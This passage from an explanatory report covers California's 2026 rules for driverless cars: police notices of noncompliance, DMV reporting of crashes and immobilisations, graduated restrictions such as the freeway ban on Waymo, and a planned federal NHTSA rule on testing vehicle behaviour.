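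California's 2026 rules fill part of this gap. Since 1 July, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance. The company must pass it to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer considers the behaviour dangerous. The California State Assembly notes that the rules set no penalty for a notice. Officers can issue notices only for violations they see, so there will be fewer notices than violations.

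Companies must also send the DMV their crash reports and quarterly figures for miles driven and immobilisations. An immobilisation is a stop in a traffic lane from which a person has to retrieve the car or drive it away. The Assembly's paper gives the San Francisco power failure as an example, but also reports that the cars eventually finished their trips. A strict reading might therefore exclude many of those 1,593 stops.

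The rules let the DMV impose milder penalties than suspending a permit. It can limit a company's fleet size, area, road types, weather or hours, or require a person in the car. If there is an "imminent hazard", it can impose these restrictions immediately. The DMV used that phrase when it barred Waymo from freeways in November. To have a restriction lifted, the company must submit data on how it corrected the problem.

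No federal rule yet requires a driverless car to pass a test of how it behaves on the road. The White House budget office lists a planned NHTSA rule on this. NHTSA would start by asking the public how to assess driverless systems, and the process is expected to lead to repeatable tests. The head of NHTSA told Bloomberg that the agency wants to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends (Stillman, *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*).
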